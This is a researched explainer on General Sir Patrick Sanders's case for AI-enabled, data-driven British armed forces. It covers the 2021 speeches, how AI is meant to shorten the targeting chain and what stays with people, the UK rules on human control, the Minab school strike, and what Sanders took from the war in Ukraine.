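# General Sir Patrick Sanders on AI, faster military decisions and a digital British Army

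## Who is Patrick Sanders, and why did Sanders want a digital force?

General Sir Patrick Sanders (born 1966) is a retired British Army officer and a member of the House of Lords. From 2019 to 2022 he led Strategic Command, which ran cyber operations, intelligence, special forces and shared digital systems for all the UK's armed services. From June 2022 to June 2024 he was Chief of the General Staff, the professional head of the British Army. In both posts Sanders argued that armed forces would win by gathering data, using artificial intelligence (AI) to make sense of it and acting on it faster than an enemy could. He made this argument most fully in one article and two speeches in 2021, when the government was giving the forces more money and telling them to modernise.

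Sanders is an infantryman by background. The Army commissioned him in 1986, and he later commanded on operations in Northern Ireland, Kosovo, Bosnia, Iraq and Afghanistan, according to his official biography, *General Sir Patrick Sanders KCB CBE DSO ADC Gen*. In Iraq he led a battalion through the 2007 siege of British bases in Basra, and in 2011 and 2012 he led Task Force Helmand in Afghanistan. He left the Ministry of Defence in December 2024. In October 2025 he became a strategic advisor to STARK, a German company that makes attack drones. The post is paid, according to ACOBA's *Business Appointment Application* (2025), a letter from the committee that then vetted outside jobs for former officials. It began four years after the 2021 speeches, so it cannot explain them, but it is a reason to treat anything he has said about drones since with care. He became a life peer in September 2026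 and discussed the legal position of soldiers who served in Northern Ireland in his maiden speech, as Forces News reported in *'Most frightened I've ever been'* (2026).

### What the two posts control

Hockenhull (2023), a later commander of Strategic Command, listed its parts in *Gen Jim Hockenhull DSEI 2023 Keynote*: intelligence, cyber and special forces, the headquarters that runs overseas operations, logistics support, medical services, overseas bases, and Defence Digital, which provides networks and computing. The command also had to make the armed services work together. General Sir Nick Carter, then head of the armed forces, confirmed that task at the command's May 2021 conference, according to the official note *Strategic Command Annual Conference 2021* (2021).

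Sanders had limited power to carry out this task. In the strategy it published under Sanders in 2021, Strategic Command described its authority as "influence beyond our organisation" and accepted that it would need the support of the whole defence establishment. Sanders could build networks and press for common standards, but the Navy, Army and Royal Air Force still chose most of the ships, vehicles and aircraft that would have to connect to those networks.

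The Chief of the General Staff is responsible for a narrower area but has more control over it. The Chief develops the Army's fighting capability, maintains its efficiency and morale, and may go directly to the Defence Secretary and the Prime Minister, according to the government's page on Sanders's successor, *Roly Walker*. So the 2021 case concerns all the services, while most of what Sanders said from June 2022 concerns the Army, which by then was partway through a reform programme called Future Soldier.

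### An initiative lost to China and Russia

Sanders argued for a digital force in a March 2021 article, *Regaining the initiative*, which begins with a memory of Basra. On the night of 28 June 2007, a blast bomb caught four soldiers who were helping to secure a road for a supply convoy, and moments later a rocket-propelled grenade flew over Sanders's head. Sanders wrote that his larger worry was that the British force had lost the initiative.

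Sanders thought the same was happening to the country. While Britain and its allies spent their strength on interventions such as Iraq, China had pursued "a strategy of winning without fighting" and Russia had combined military force with disinformation to redraw borders and weaken other societies. He believed both were gaining a decisive lead in military technology. He warned of a *fait accompli*, in which Britain would find that it had given in before anyone fired a shot. Much of this contest takes place in what officers call the grey zone, meaning hostile activity below the level of open war.

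His remedy was multi-domain integration, which meant making forces on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace act as one. The British services had long run "joint" operations, in which separately designed forces cooperate. By July 2020 Sanders had told an air power audience that this was no longer enough. In the March article's example of integration, a soldier in contact with the enemy would draw at once on satellite surveillance, cyber defences and other sensors, then order a drone swarm or a long-range missile strike from a ship or aircraft.

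Strategic Command cited Russia's intervention in Syria in 2015 as a real example. Russia fired cruise missiles from the Caspian Sea, placed submarines in the eastern Mediterranean, set up layered air defences, tested new drones, kept supplies flowing through a port and an airbase, and ran an influence campaign. The example supports the claim that Russia could combine many kinds of force in one campaign. It is weaker support for the digital part of the argument, because most of the list is conventional weapons and logistics, and the command said only that space and cyber capabilities had "likely" played a part.

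### AI as "first among equals"

On 26 May 2021 Sanders spoke at the annual Strategic Command conference, held with the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence research institute. He described a "technological tsunami" that included biotechnology, quantum technology, semiconductors, robotics and 5G. AI was "first among equals", The Stack reported, because Sanders expected it to speed up progress in all the other fields. He also expected AI to leave only seconds for some military decisions.

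Sanders promised a defence AI strategy for that summer. Army Technology reported the three principles that were to guide it:

- adopt and exploit AI for defence "at scale";
- strengthen the UK's defence and security "ecosystem", its network of companies and researchers;
- shape the development of AI worldwide so that it supports "security, stability and democratic values".

He also announced a Defence AI Centre, to open within the year as part of a wider digital organisation called The Foundry. In March he had credited the Prime Minister with the vision for the centre. Both promises were met late. The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) is dated June 2022, and the centre began operations that year. The centre's project teams worked across three existing bodies, covering digital services, defence science and equipment buying, according to The Stack's *The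 Ministry of Defence now has a dedicated AI centre operational*. Early projects included uncrewed ground vehicles and software to help drones approach a target unseen. The centre provided expertise and shared services but had no command over the armed forces' own AI work, and the Ministry of Defence stated that AI in defence had "no single overall owner".

Sanders emphasised software because it could change sooner than hardware. In the May speech, he told the conference that the hardware would stay the same until 2025 but the software would change. A warship or armoured vehicle takes many years to order and build, so near-term improvements had to come from better use of the equipment already in service. This required a different way of buying, and The Stack quoted Sanders's call for a "two-speed acquisition system", with a faster track for software and more willingness to take risks.

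### "Software defined, hardware enabled"

Sanders made the boldest version of this argument on 14 September 2021 at DSEI, a large arms fair in London. In *UK Strategic Commander DSEI 2021 Speech*, Sanders (2021) said that battlefield advantage would come from the ability to "sense, understand and orchestrate" across all the domains faster than the enemy. It "will not come from platforms", which are crewed vehicles, ships or aircraft that carry weapons or sensors. He complained that public debate focused on the number of warships, fighter squadrons and regular soldiers. A force built around those numbers would be expensive and complex, and an enemy could destroy it piece by piece.

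He called the alternative "software defined, hardware enabled" and named its parts. Large numbers of sensors collect data, and resilient networks carry it even when an enemy attacks some of the links. Cloud computing stores and processes the data in shared systems at several levels of secrecy, while edge computing does some of the processing on or near the sensors. Machine learning, in which software finds patterns from examples, picks out what matters and helps the commander choose. Autonomous systems cheap enough to lose then carry out part of the action, sometimes in swarms. The army can change what its equipment does by updating the software instead of replacing the equipment. Sanders expected such a force to depend more on drones and missiles than on crewed platforms.

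Sanders had described the groundwork a year earlier, in a July 2020 speech to the Air and Space Power Conference. Networks were to be the "train tracks" that carry data from sensors to effectors, which are whatever acts on a target, such as a gun, a missile or a jammer. The forces would need a single cloud with common standards, and access rules that allies and intelligence agencies could trust. Applications would have to plug into any part of the system, much as they do on a phone, and data would have to pass safely between levels of secrecy. AI would be one of the tools running on this system. The forces were far from having such a system in 2020. Sanders complained that they treated their data as "effluent" and that even some recent equipment could not share what it collected.

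To show how far the forces had fallen behind civilian industry, Sanders told the arms fair that a self-driving car's processor had 800 times the power of the most advanced one on any military platform, the F-35 fighter's, and that the car also had more sensors. The figure is hard to check because he did not name the car or the chip, or say how processing power was measured. Processing power also does not translate directly into fighting power, since a combat aircraft's computer has to meet security and reliability demands that a car's does not. The comparison works better as a complaint about procurement, because carmakers were fitting new processors much faster than defence ministries could.

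Sanders had in mind only "narrow AI at this stage", meaning AI built for a particular task, such as finding vehicles in images. He named five military uses: autonomous systems, swarming, cyber defence, decision support and intelligence processing. Intelligence processing handles large volumes of incoming data, and Janes reported that Sanders told a policy conference he could not exploit data and intelligence without AI. Decision support helps a commander choose between courses of action. Cyber defence protects the networks on which everything else runs. Autonomous systems and swarming involve machines that move and act, alone or in coordinated groups. Sanders did not rank the five uses or say which was closest to working.

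### "More need of Q"

Sanders thought none of this would work with the workforce he had. He praised it as brave and inventive, but said at the arms fair that it lacked the culture for integration and the skills for a digital age. Officers received no joint education until they had served about 15 to 20 years, but Sanders wanted the most junior ranks to understand all five domains. He wanted "penta-phibians" who could work in all five, as the Royal Marines do in two.

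He also said that computer scientists, data engineers and cyber operators should have equal status with "the traditional warrior elite", and that coding and data literacy should count as core skills alongside weapon handling. "I have more need of Q, than I do 007 or M," he told the audience, referring to the inventor who equips James Bond. According to Army Technology, he had said at the RUSI conference that cyber specialists were as vital as F-35 pilots or submariners, and were in contact with the enemy more often. To find such people, he proposed a larger and more varied reserve, a digital academy, and careers that would let people move between the forces, industry and universities.

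The diagnosis is persuasive regardless of any forecast about AI, because a force that cannot manage its data needs these people. The remedy is less complete, because Sanders spoke about status and flexible careers but left out pay. He told the same audience that Britain produced too few science and engineering graduates and that the digital sector was growing 2.6 times faster than the wider economy, so private employers would be bidding hard for the same engineers.

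### Where the case is thin

Much of the urgency in 2021 came from the idea of a race with one winner. Britain ranked third in a 2019 global AI index, behind the United States and China, but Sanders argued that the ranking hid a huge gap in a "winner takes all competition", as Army Technology reported. He also cited Vladimir Putin's remark that the nation that leads in AI will rule the world. Neither the ranking nor the remark shows that the country with the second-best military AI loses wars. The argument also sits uneasily with Strategic Command's own strategy, which warned that new technology was becoming accessible to more and more adversaries. If rivals can buy or copy a technology, an early lead in it may not last. A different form of the race argument is still in use. City AM's *UK defence chief* reported a June 2026 speech in which the present head of the armed forces, Air Chief Marshal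 Sir Richard Knighton, warned that Britain would lose future wars unless it kept up with new AI models every six months or quicker. Having to renew a lead twice a year is a good reason to hurry, but it does not fit well with the idea that the winner takes all.

Sanders also relied heavily on technology executives. In March he quoted Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who had told the US Senate that advantage would shift from force size and armaments towards data, computing power and algorithms. In September he quoted Sundar Pichai, the head of Google's parent company, who ranked AI above fire and electricity. Both men know the technology well and come from a company that sells it. Even if their forecasts about AI in general prove right, they don't establish how a brigade with better data would fare against one with more guns.

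Sanders was vaguest about that trade. In March he had called ships, armoured vehicles and aircraft critical to Britain's commitments to its allies; six months later he told the arms fair that they would not be the source of advantage. The two statements are compatible if platforms are necessary but no longer decisive. But a defence minister could not use them to decide how many tanks to give up for a better network, and after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine Sanders put more stress on armour and numbers.

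Sanders also gave no measure of how much advantage data brings. He cited no exercise in which a connected force beat an unconnected one of equal size, and no figure for time saved or targets found. The strategy's tests of success were similarly loose, such as data that is "timely, accurate and trustworthy". In September 2021 Sanders was still asking companies to help him build synthetic environments, computer simulations in which the forces could run war games and try out different designs. These could have helped to measure this advantage.

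## How is AI meant to speed up a military decision, and what is left to people?

A force that spots a target has to report it, decide what to do and act before the target moves. The British Army calls this sequence the sensor-decider-effector chain. Sanders used the terms "kill chains" and "sensor-to-effector loop". Neither term includes the decider, whose role is at the centre of the dispute over military AI.

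### The chain, step by step

The Army explained the chain to the public in late 2022, when 450 British soldiers were in California for trials with US and Australian forces. In the example from the British Army's *Project Convergence 22*, a Watchkeeper drone or a hidden team of soldiers sees what appears to be a lone enemy tank.

The drone or the team is the sensor, which collects images and reports what is there and where. If the tank is firing on friendly troops, soldiers may already have authority to destroy it with a Javelin anti-tank missile without going through the longer chain. Otherwise the report goes, often automatically, to a headquarters and as many other units as possible. AI can help by searching hours of video for shapes that look like vehicles, so a person has to check only the likely ones.

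The headquarters is the decider. Staff there combine, or "fuse", the report with others into a single picture, and the Army wrote that AI increasingly supports this work. For instance, software can check whether two reports describe the same tank. An officer then judges whether to destroy the tank. Following it could reveal more enemy positions, and four targets a kilometre away might be a more urgent threat. If the officer chooses to attack, software can help match the target to an effector by listing which weapons are in range, loaded and free. The headquarters then sends an order.

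In the Army's example, the effector is an M270, a vehicle that launches rockets. Its crew receive the order and fire. The soldiers who first saw the tank may then check the damage and report back to headquarters, which completes what Sanders calls a "loop".

In one experiment in California, sensors on an F-35 fighter were meant to communicate directly with a rocket launcher, "without the need for HQ". The Army described the experiment while trials were still running. It gave no timings or results and did not explain who would approve a strike. The pilot or the launcher's crew could still do so, but they might know less than headquarters about what else was near the target.

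There is some British evidence that AI saves time in a headquarters. In May 2021, during the large annual exercise Spring Storm, soldiers from the 20th Armoured Infantry Brigade tried out a machine learning system that processed data on terrain and surroundings to help them plan. The Ministry of Defence reported in its 2022 AI strategy that planning with the system was significantly faster than planning by the human team, and that the results were as good or better, but it gave no figures. The trial tested planning, which is a different task from recognising a target and deciding whether to attack it.

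### Where the minutes go

Minutes matter when a target is moving. For example, if a drone loses sight of a vehicle driving at 30 km/h, the vehicle can be 500 m away after one minute and 5 km away after ten. If nobody knows which way it went, the area to search grows with the square of the time, from about 0.8 square kilometres to about 79. A drone that keeps the vehicle in view removes most of this problem, so a fast decision matters most when the drone cannot stay.

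In the invented example below, the whole chain takes 20 minutes. Only the analysis stage changes in the second column of times.

| Stage | Original chain | Faster analysis | Faster analysis and approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect and report | 2 min | 2 min | 2 min |
| Analyse | 8 min | 1 min | 1 min |
| Approve | 7 min | 7 min | 1 min |
| Send order and fire | 3 min | 3 min | 3 min |
| **Total** | **20 min** | **13 min** | **7 min** |
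| Distance the vehicle covers | 10 km | 6.5 km | 3.5 km |

AI that makes analysis eight times faster saves only seven minutes. Even if analysis took no time, the chain would still take 12 minutes. To cut the total from minutes to seconds, a force has to shorten every stage, including the one where a person decides.

Faster analysis also changes the approver's job. At eight minutes per target, one analysis team produces seven or eight targets an hour, and an approver who needs seven minutes for each can just keep up. At one minute per target, the team produces 60 an hour, so the approver has to let targets wait, get help from several colleagues, or spend far less time on each one. Alternatively, the force could give the approver the seven minutes saved on each target, which would double the time for checks and keep the chain at 20 minutes.

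### Where the chain breaks

AI can't speed up a decision if the report it relies on never arrives. An enemy can jam the link between a drone and a headquarters, as both sides do in Ukraine. The British forces also have a problem of their own making. In RUSI's *How the UK will fight wars in the age of ‘killer robots’* (2026), the researcher Noah Sylvia warned that some essential military programs are decades old and "don't connect to each other". The ministry has to modernise them before it can add AI. If someone has to copy a grid reference by hand from one screen to another, that can easily use up the minutes an algorithm saved.

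Software can also identify the wrong thing. The campaign group Drone Wars made this objection to ASGARD, the Army's newer targeting system, in *UK crossing the line as it implements use of AI*. The group argued that such a system may find tanks on an open plain in an exercise, but most wars take place in complicated urban areas. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the companion policy to the AI strategy, accepts part of this point by listing the risk that AI may behave unpredictably in new or complex environments. A good result on a training area is therefore weak evidence of how a system will perform in a city.

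An AI system that works as designed can still fail if its data is bad. During the 2026 war with Iran, a US strike hit a school in Minab. Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, cite allegations that the strike relied on out-of-date information. An algorithm reportedly picked the target, and the people checking it missed the error. A United Nations fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the strike was a potential war crime.

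The pace of approval may have contributed to the error. Drone Wars' *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* quotes a Bloomberg investigation, which found that staff had to reassess and approve more than a thousand potential targets in days, work that had taken weeks or months in earlier conflicts. The approver in the worked example faced the same problem on a much smaller scale. The case shows that having a person in the chain is not enough if that person has too little time or the same wrong data. It does not prove that AI caused the error, since an old target list can mislead a human analyst too.

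### "From minutes to seconds", with people holding the whip hand

In his May 2021 speech, Sanders said that AI would "compress decision timeframes from minutes to seconds" and allow attacks on a larger scale. Army Technology reported that he believed people could not defend against AI-enabled cyber attacks, disinformation, drone swarms or missiles without AI of their own. He repeated Eric Schmidt's warning that trying to do so would be an "invitation to disaster".

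The claim is easiest to accept for missiles. A hypersonic missile flies at five times the speed of sound or more, roughly 1.7 km a second, so it covers 50 km in about half a minute. A crew that needed a minute to confer would be too late to stop it. Cyber attacks can be faster still. The claim fits disinformation poorly, because a false story spreads over hours or days and the response is rarely a matter of seconds. Sanders also spoke of machines making "thousands of manoeuvres per second at hypersonic speeds", which might describe software but not any single missile.

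All four of his examples were about defence, so they do not show that a force has to attack within seconds. An army that wants to hit a moving launcher still has an obvious reason to hurry.

In the same month, Sanders told the *Telegraph* that people must stay in command. The quotations here come second-hand from *AI is the ‘one ring to rule them all’*, an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT, so their selection and framing deserve some caution. Sanders said it would be "mad" for Britain not to try to lead in AI, which offered a chance to begin developing autonomy. But he said machines must "support humans", who must have "the whip hand". His example was a computer that searches gigabytes of data to spot a disturbance on a road. He said this kind of help moves people "up the value chain", leaving them to make the judgements.

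According to RT, Sanders drew the ethical line between narrow AI, which relies on people, and general AI, which makes its own decisions. That line is in the wrong place, because "narrow" describes how many tasks a system can do, not how closely people supervise it. A gun that can only detect and shoot down missiles is very narrow, but it can still fire without human approval. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 strategy used a more useful scale with five levels, from equipment that a person operates throughout to systems that make independent decisions within goals people have set. Narrow AI appears from the third level, where a machine carries out a preset task independently once an operator has started it.

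Sanders's two claims can both hold if people exercise command before the attack begins. A ship's captain can decide when to switch on an automatic defence, which area it covers and what kinds of object it may shoot at. The machine then reacts within those limits in seconds. This is reasonable for incoming missiles because they are distinctive, the area is small and waiting may kill everyone on board. The captain still has to allow for risks when setting the limits, such as a friendly aircraft entering the area.

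A decision to attack people is different because whether someone is a fighter, a civilian or a soldier trying to surrender depends on context that can change after anyone sets the rules. It also usually allows more time. In the Army's own example, an officer has time to ask whether to follow the tank instead of destroying it. Sanders's two claims conflict if a force cuts such a decision to seconds, because a person may still approve the attack but will have little chance to notice a mistake.

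Pausing for human checks also carries a military risk, because an enemy may not wait. In published evidence to a House of Lords committee, Keith Dear discussed adding "speed bumps" to fast automated decisions. He said financial regulators can force every trader to accept the same delay, but nobody can do that in war. Another witness, James Black, agreed about the trade-off but argued that the risk of escalation depends on the safeguards as well as the speed. Their exchange provides a sound argument against one fixed delay for every system, but a weaker one for removing checks from slower decisions, where a few minutes may make little difference.

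### What the rules require

In its 2022 AI strategy, the Ministry of Defence described speed in language close to that of Sanders. It said new technologies would probably shorten decision times and often require responses "at machine speed". The strategy's default method is human-machine teaming, in which software does the rapid analysis and people supply judgement and take responsibility. The ministry also promised to license military AI operators and retest them regularly "where appropriate". Its only unconditional commitment was that people would always keep political control of Britain's nuclear weapons.

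In the companion policy, the UK Ministry of Defence did not rule out AI in weapons, but required "context-appropriate human involvement" in any that identify, select and attack targets. A person might supervise the weapon as it operates or control it by setting its limits beforehand. The ministry gave defence against hypersonic missiles as a case where live supervision could be too slow, but it did not restrict control by preset limits to defensive weapons. Officials were to decide the right form of control case by case, which gives commanders flexibility but makes it hard for an outsider to know what the rule forbids.

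The policy promised rigorous trials and a legal review of every new weapon. It also acknowledged that AI is harder to test and certify because people often cannot tell how a system reached its answer. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022) summarises the ethical principles behind the policy. One principle requires clear human responsibility and defined means of human control throughout a system's life.

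The British Army (2023) applied these ideas to its own work in its *Approach to Artificial Intelligence*. In the foreword, Sanders called the approach "purposely disruptive" and promised "a strong ethical and legal foundation". In the main text, the Army said it would use AI to support human decisions rather than replace them, and repeated the ministry's principle that nobody can hand over responsibility to a machine. It also wanted to make decisions faster than an enemy and speed up targeting. As the worked example shows, the Army can meet all these aims together only if most of the time it saves comes from stages other than approval.

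A new Army AI Centre was to oversee the work and advise on ethical, legal and technical checks, including for officers who manage activities that could endanger life. Teams would test ideas through small, quick prototypes before wider use, and people had to be able to audit and understand the systems' output. These are sensible requirements, but the Army set no maximum error rate for a targeting tool and no minimum time for a person to review its advice. It also told the centre to "govern and accelerate" AI, two aims that will sometimes conflict.

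In November 2024, after Sanders had left the Army's top post, the UK Ministry of Defence issued more binding instructions in *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). The directive covers all defence projects that include AI and is based on "meaningful human control". In its cover note, the ministry described the directive as an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development. Teams that could not yet meet a requirement were expected to understand the risk and plan how to comply. The directive does not list banned systems, because the ministry thought it much more likely that a given idea could be made acceptable than that it was inherently unacceptable.

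Each major organisation in the UK Ministry of Defence has since appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer to oversee compliance, according to the UK Defence Journal's *MoD publishes report on responsible military AI*. The ministry expects these officers to make sure their organisation has the right processes to follow the ethical principles. Each officer is a named person who can be held to account, but they work inside the organisation whose AI they oversee.

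### Is oversight keeping up?

Cole and Wilkinson, who were among several critics in 2026, accept that AI has military advantages and want Britain to develop it responsibly. They warn that rapid investment could weaken security unless the government also pays for safeguards, including mandatory testing and openness about how the forces use AI. The 2024 directive partly addresses this by requiring checks that systems work, but it gives the public no way to see whether teams have carried them out.

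Secrecy also concerns Iain Overton of Action on Armed Violence, a charity that studies harm from weapons. Overton (2026), in *Britain's military AI revolution*, criticised the forces' reliance on private contractors and weak safeguards. Overton (2026), in *Autonomous military targeting*, added that the ministry fails to record civilian harm. Without a record of the civilians that British strikes kill or injure, nobody can check whether AI makes targeting more precise, or whether a faster system harms more or fewer civilians.

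Thomas (2026), in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*, reported that the ministry leaves individual staff to verify AI-generated information. The finding is about policy documents and isn't direct evidence about targeting, but it suggests that the ministry is willing to rely on individual diligence where it could have a system of checks.

Chris Cole, the director of Drone Wars, went further, telling Computer Weekly that faster targeting erodes human oversight and will "inevitably" mean more civilian casualties. His point about oversight is persuasive when the time saved comes from human review. But "inevitably" is too strong, because a force could use quicker analysis to give people longer to check. The Minab case gives some reason to doubt that commanders would do so under pressure.

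Knighton (2026), the head of the armed forces, set out the official position in *Chief of Defence Staff Speech at London Tech Week* in June 2026, months before Cole and Wilkinson or Overton published these criticisms. He said that humans, not machines, are accountable for decisions about lethal force, and that "we will not compromise on this". He promised a new advisory group that would include experts on ethics as well as technology. He also called for much faster adoption and argued that the forces should accept greater risks when the opportunity is greater. He praised AI for speeding up US target identification in Iran but did not mention the school.

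Knighton's commitment establishes who takes the blame, but an officer can be fully accountable for a decision they had only ten seconds to check. The critics question whether the person who approves a strike has enough time, good enough information and real freedom to refuse.

Political support for strict control is not certain either. *UK needs autonomous killer weapons* (2026), a repost of uncertain reliability, quotes an MP and former commando who had spoken to the *Financial Times*. He favoured a human in the loop but wanted to be able to remove that person "when required", because he said Britain's enemies would not care. The remark predates the government that took office later in the summer and is not official policy. But it extends Sanders's argument about defence at machine speed to weapons in general, which the 2022 policy could allow because it includes the option of control through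 preset limits.

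## What did Sanders conclude from the war in Ukraine?

Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and Sanders became head of the Army that June. Over the next 18 months he argued that the war had confirmed the value of soldiers, armour and ammunition, but he still called for a force built on data and AI.

### "Our 1937 moment"

Sanders gave his first public speech as head of the Army on 28 June 2022, at RUSI's Land Warfare Conference. "This is our 1937 moment," he said, according to Forces News' *Army chief*. He said Britain was not at war, but that a failure to contain Russian expansion could draw it into one. He quoted a 1937 article by Bernard Montgomery, then a brigadier and later a Second World War commander. In the passage that UK Defence Journal reprinted, Montgomery urged the Army to drop any practice it kept only out of habit.

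Sanders's predecessor, Carleton-Smith, had also used 1937 as a warning in *Chief of the General Staff*, a speech given in September 2021, before the invasion. He cited a War Office memorandum from that year in which the Army's then chief thought it a bad moment to disturb an organisation with "valuable traditions". Sanders added a lesson about time to Carleton-Smith's lesson about modernising, because he thought the Army might have to fight with much of the equipment it already had.

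His response was Operation Mobilise, a programme to ready the Army for war in Europe. Its purpose was to convince Russia that it could not win a quick local victory against NATO. Forces News' *Operation MOBILISE* described four lines of work:

- raise readiness through more training in urban combat and in using tanks, infantry and artillery together, rebuild stockpiles, and check how many vehicles could deploy;
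- speed up the new equipment planned under Future Soldier, including long-range weapons, air defence, communications and electronic warfare;
- rethink how the Army fights, with a doctrine tied to particular ground and to NATO's war plans;
- look again at the Army's structure.

The digital programme therefore continued inside Operation Mobilise, but Sanders now put land power first. "You can't cyber your way across a river," he said. According to EurAsian Times' *UK Military Chief ‘Heaps Praises’ On Russia*, he thought long-range attacks by air, sea or cyber were "unlikely to dominate on their own", because only an army can hold and regain territory. This is a modest claim, since few people think hackers or warships alone could push an army out of a town, and in 2021 Sanders himself had proposed combining every kind of force.

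UnHerd (2022) quoted Sanders's warning that artillery battles in Ukraine were using ammunition at rates that would exhaust the combined stockpiles of several NATO countries. A digital army that uses software to find targets faster will also fire its shells faster, so a small stockpile will run out sooner.

### "Mass is still indispensable"

Sanders returned to the conference in June 2023 and said that "mass is still indispensable". The longer extract in Defence Connect's *Mass still critical to winning the fight* shows that by mass he meant an army's stockpiles, factories and plan to replace its losses, as well as the number of soldiers in the first battle. He said that to focus only on those soldiers "is to prepare for failure".

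He also warned against drawing lessons from Ukraine too quickly. According to Breaking Defense's *With an eye on Ukraine, head of British Army*, he wondered what shape the Army would be in if it had "sold off our armor" in the first days after the invasion to buy Bayraktar TB2s or one-way attack drones. The TB2 is a large Turkish drone that drops guided weapons and returns to base, while a one-way attack drone flies into its target and explodes.

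The warning was reasonable on the evidence then available. Wavell Room, a British military website, cited a RUSI finding that artillery had caused more than 70% of battlefield casualties. Sanders was also right that an army could easily buy the wrong drone, since the small, cheap drones that now do much of the killing in Ukraine have little in common with a TB2. But he treated the TB2 and the one-way drone as the same kind of risk, and one-way drones have since become central to the war.

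Sanders argued against giving up armour before the Army had something that could do the same job. But he wanted modern replacements for its older vehicles, which he called "rotary dial telephones in an iPhone age".

### What the 40% figure can support

In his keynote at the DSEI arms fair in September 2023, Sanders said that pilot error accounted for 40% of losses in the Ukrainian drone campaign (Sanders, 2023, *General Sir Patrick Sanders DSEI 2023 Keynote Speech*). He inferred that human skill matters most when jamming is so heavy that automation fails. He used this to argue for better training across the Army, including for infantry and cyber specialists.

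He gave no source for the figure and did not explain how it was calculated, which drones it covered, over what period, or what counted as a loss. The definition of a loss matters because a one-way drone is destroyed even when it hits its target. The causes of losses are also hard to separate. If jamming cuts a pilot's video and the drone hits a tree, one investigator might record pilot error and another jamming.

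If the figure is right and refers to reusable drones, training that eliminated pilot error would cut losses by 40%, all else being equal. The average drone would then survive about two-thirds more flights. That would make the training very worthwhile, but the other 60% of losses would remain, so the figure cannot show that skill matters more than numbers, design or resistance to jamming.

An engineer could even use it to argue for more automation. Onboard software can steer a drone over the last stretch to its target without a radio link, which leaves the enemy less to jam and the pilot fewer chances to make a mistake. Developers on both sides are trying this. Hauschild (2026) reported in *Race to build drone swarms could decide Ukraine, says Petraeus* that a Ukrainian company tested ten fully autonomous drones in battle in 2024, and that Russian drones found in Zaporizhzhia carried experimental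 AI targeting. Sanders's inference holds for automation that depends on satellite navigation or a radio link, but it weakens as drones stop needing either.

### Kill chains beside trenches

In *Polycrisis*, a December 2023 article for the Army's own research centre, Sanders wrote that "AI-enabled kill chains" operated in Ukraine on the same battlefield as trenches and artillery barrages like those of the First World War. He argued that disruptive technology would affect how armies fight but would "not change war fundamentally", because war still depends on the will of soldiers. AI would "just change the route" to three lasting needs: integration, expert people and partners.

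Those needs are close to what he had asked for in 2021. He had then ranked AI first among new technologies, but now presented it as a means to older ends. The argument is sound but too general to guide a purchase. Machine guns, for example, did not change the need for soldiers' courage, but they did change what a sensible commander would order soldiers to do.

He also stood by the 1937 comparison, saying Russia was spending "36 per cent of GDP on rearming". The figure is almost certainly a slip, because three months earlier he had said that about a third of Russian *government spending* went to defence, which is a far smaller share of the economy.

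### Why it is so hard to hide

Trenches have returned partly because the battlefield is now "transparent", so heavily watched that forces can rarely hide. Drones circle overhead for hours, satellites cover the rear, and thermal cameras detect warm engines and bodies at night. Every radio transmission reveals the radio's position. AI speeds up the search through all this data.

The phrase does not appear in Sanders's September 2023 speech, his December article or the published extracts from his two June speeches. Among heads of the Army, Carleton-Smith came closest to it when he described "a much more transparent battlespace, effectively one giant sensor" five months before the invasion. Lieutenant General Sir Ralph Wooddisse, who commanded the Field Army under Sanders, described the same thing at the June 2023 conference. In the British Army's *Preparing for war is the best way of securing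 peace*, he said that forces can see further and in more detail, hiding is much harder, and long-range weapons and faster data processing let forces strike more targets at greater distances. Sanders's closest remarks were about AI-enabled kill chains and the contest over radio signals.

Concentrating forces is dangerous when the enemy can see them, because one sighting can reveal a whole unit. An enemy drone can find 30 vehicles by finding the one wood where they are parked. If the vehicles are spread over 30 hiding places, the enemy has to find each one and may use a separate weapon on it. A large headquarters is an especially good target because its tents, generators, vehicles and aerials are hard to hide and its loss can leave thousands of soldiers without orders. In early 2026, General Sir Roly Walker, who succeeded Sanders, said in the British Army's *International Armoured Vehicle Conference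 2026* (2026) that either side in Ukraine strikes what it sees "within a matter of minutes", in a zone about 1,000 km long and 400 km deep.

Dispersal is the first response. In the U.S. Army's *3rd Mobile Brigade Combat Team 101st Airborne Division Continuous Transformation Media Roundtable*, Colonel Ryan Bell described splitting a brigade into small patrols and ambushes during an exercise, then combining their effects when needed. New camouflage and radio signals helped them stay hidden. But scattered troops are harder to supply, command and rescue. Bell's drones also produced more than 25,000 sighting reports in ten days, about one every 35 seconds. At that rate, a staff could quickly come to depend on AI to sort them.

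Deception makes the enemy's information less reliable. Dummy vehicles and false radio traffic can draw fire, or at least make an analyst spend time checking them. Electronic warfare jams a drone's control signal or satellite navigation, although a powerful jammer also reveals its own position.

This is a problem for the force Sanders described in 2021, because its sensors and headquarters have to exchange data constantly, much of it by radio that an enemy can detect. The network that helps the army see more may therefore also make it easier to find. Commanders have to decide when to transmit and which units can work in radio silence, though a silent unit cannot use much of the network.

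### Did Sanders change position?

In September 2021 Sanders linked the focus on troop numbers to an "industrial age force", as Janes reported. Nine months later he said it would be "perverse" for the head of the Army to advocate making it smaller while a land war raged in Europe. He was now defending the troop numbers he had earlier treated as a distraction.

One explanation is that the war gave Sanders evidence about ammunition, losses and replacements that he did not have in 2021. A long war that uses up shells and people at this rate is a good reason to value reserves of both. It is weaker evidence for the value of tanks, and Sanders cited no battle that tanks had decided.

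Another possible explanation is his new job, since the government planned to cut the Army to 72,500 soldiers and resisting cuts is part of what its chief does. Sanders also became more sceptical about what the other services could do. In January 2024 he told an armoured vehicle conference that Britain could not rely on its naval and air power, according to Defence Today's *UK must train citizens for war warns outgoing army chief* (2024). But he told the arms fair in September 2023 that renewing the Army "doesn't need new money" and that asking for more would be irresponsible, which suggests that a bigger budget was not his only aim.

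Some still suspect that armies choose the forces they already like. At the 2026 Land Warfare Conference, Knighton, the head of the armed forces, asked whether the army being designed was the one the state needed or the one the institution preferred, according to AthenaLab's *Who adapts first prevails* (2026).

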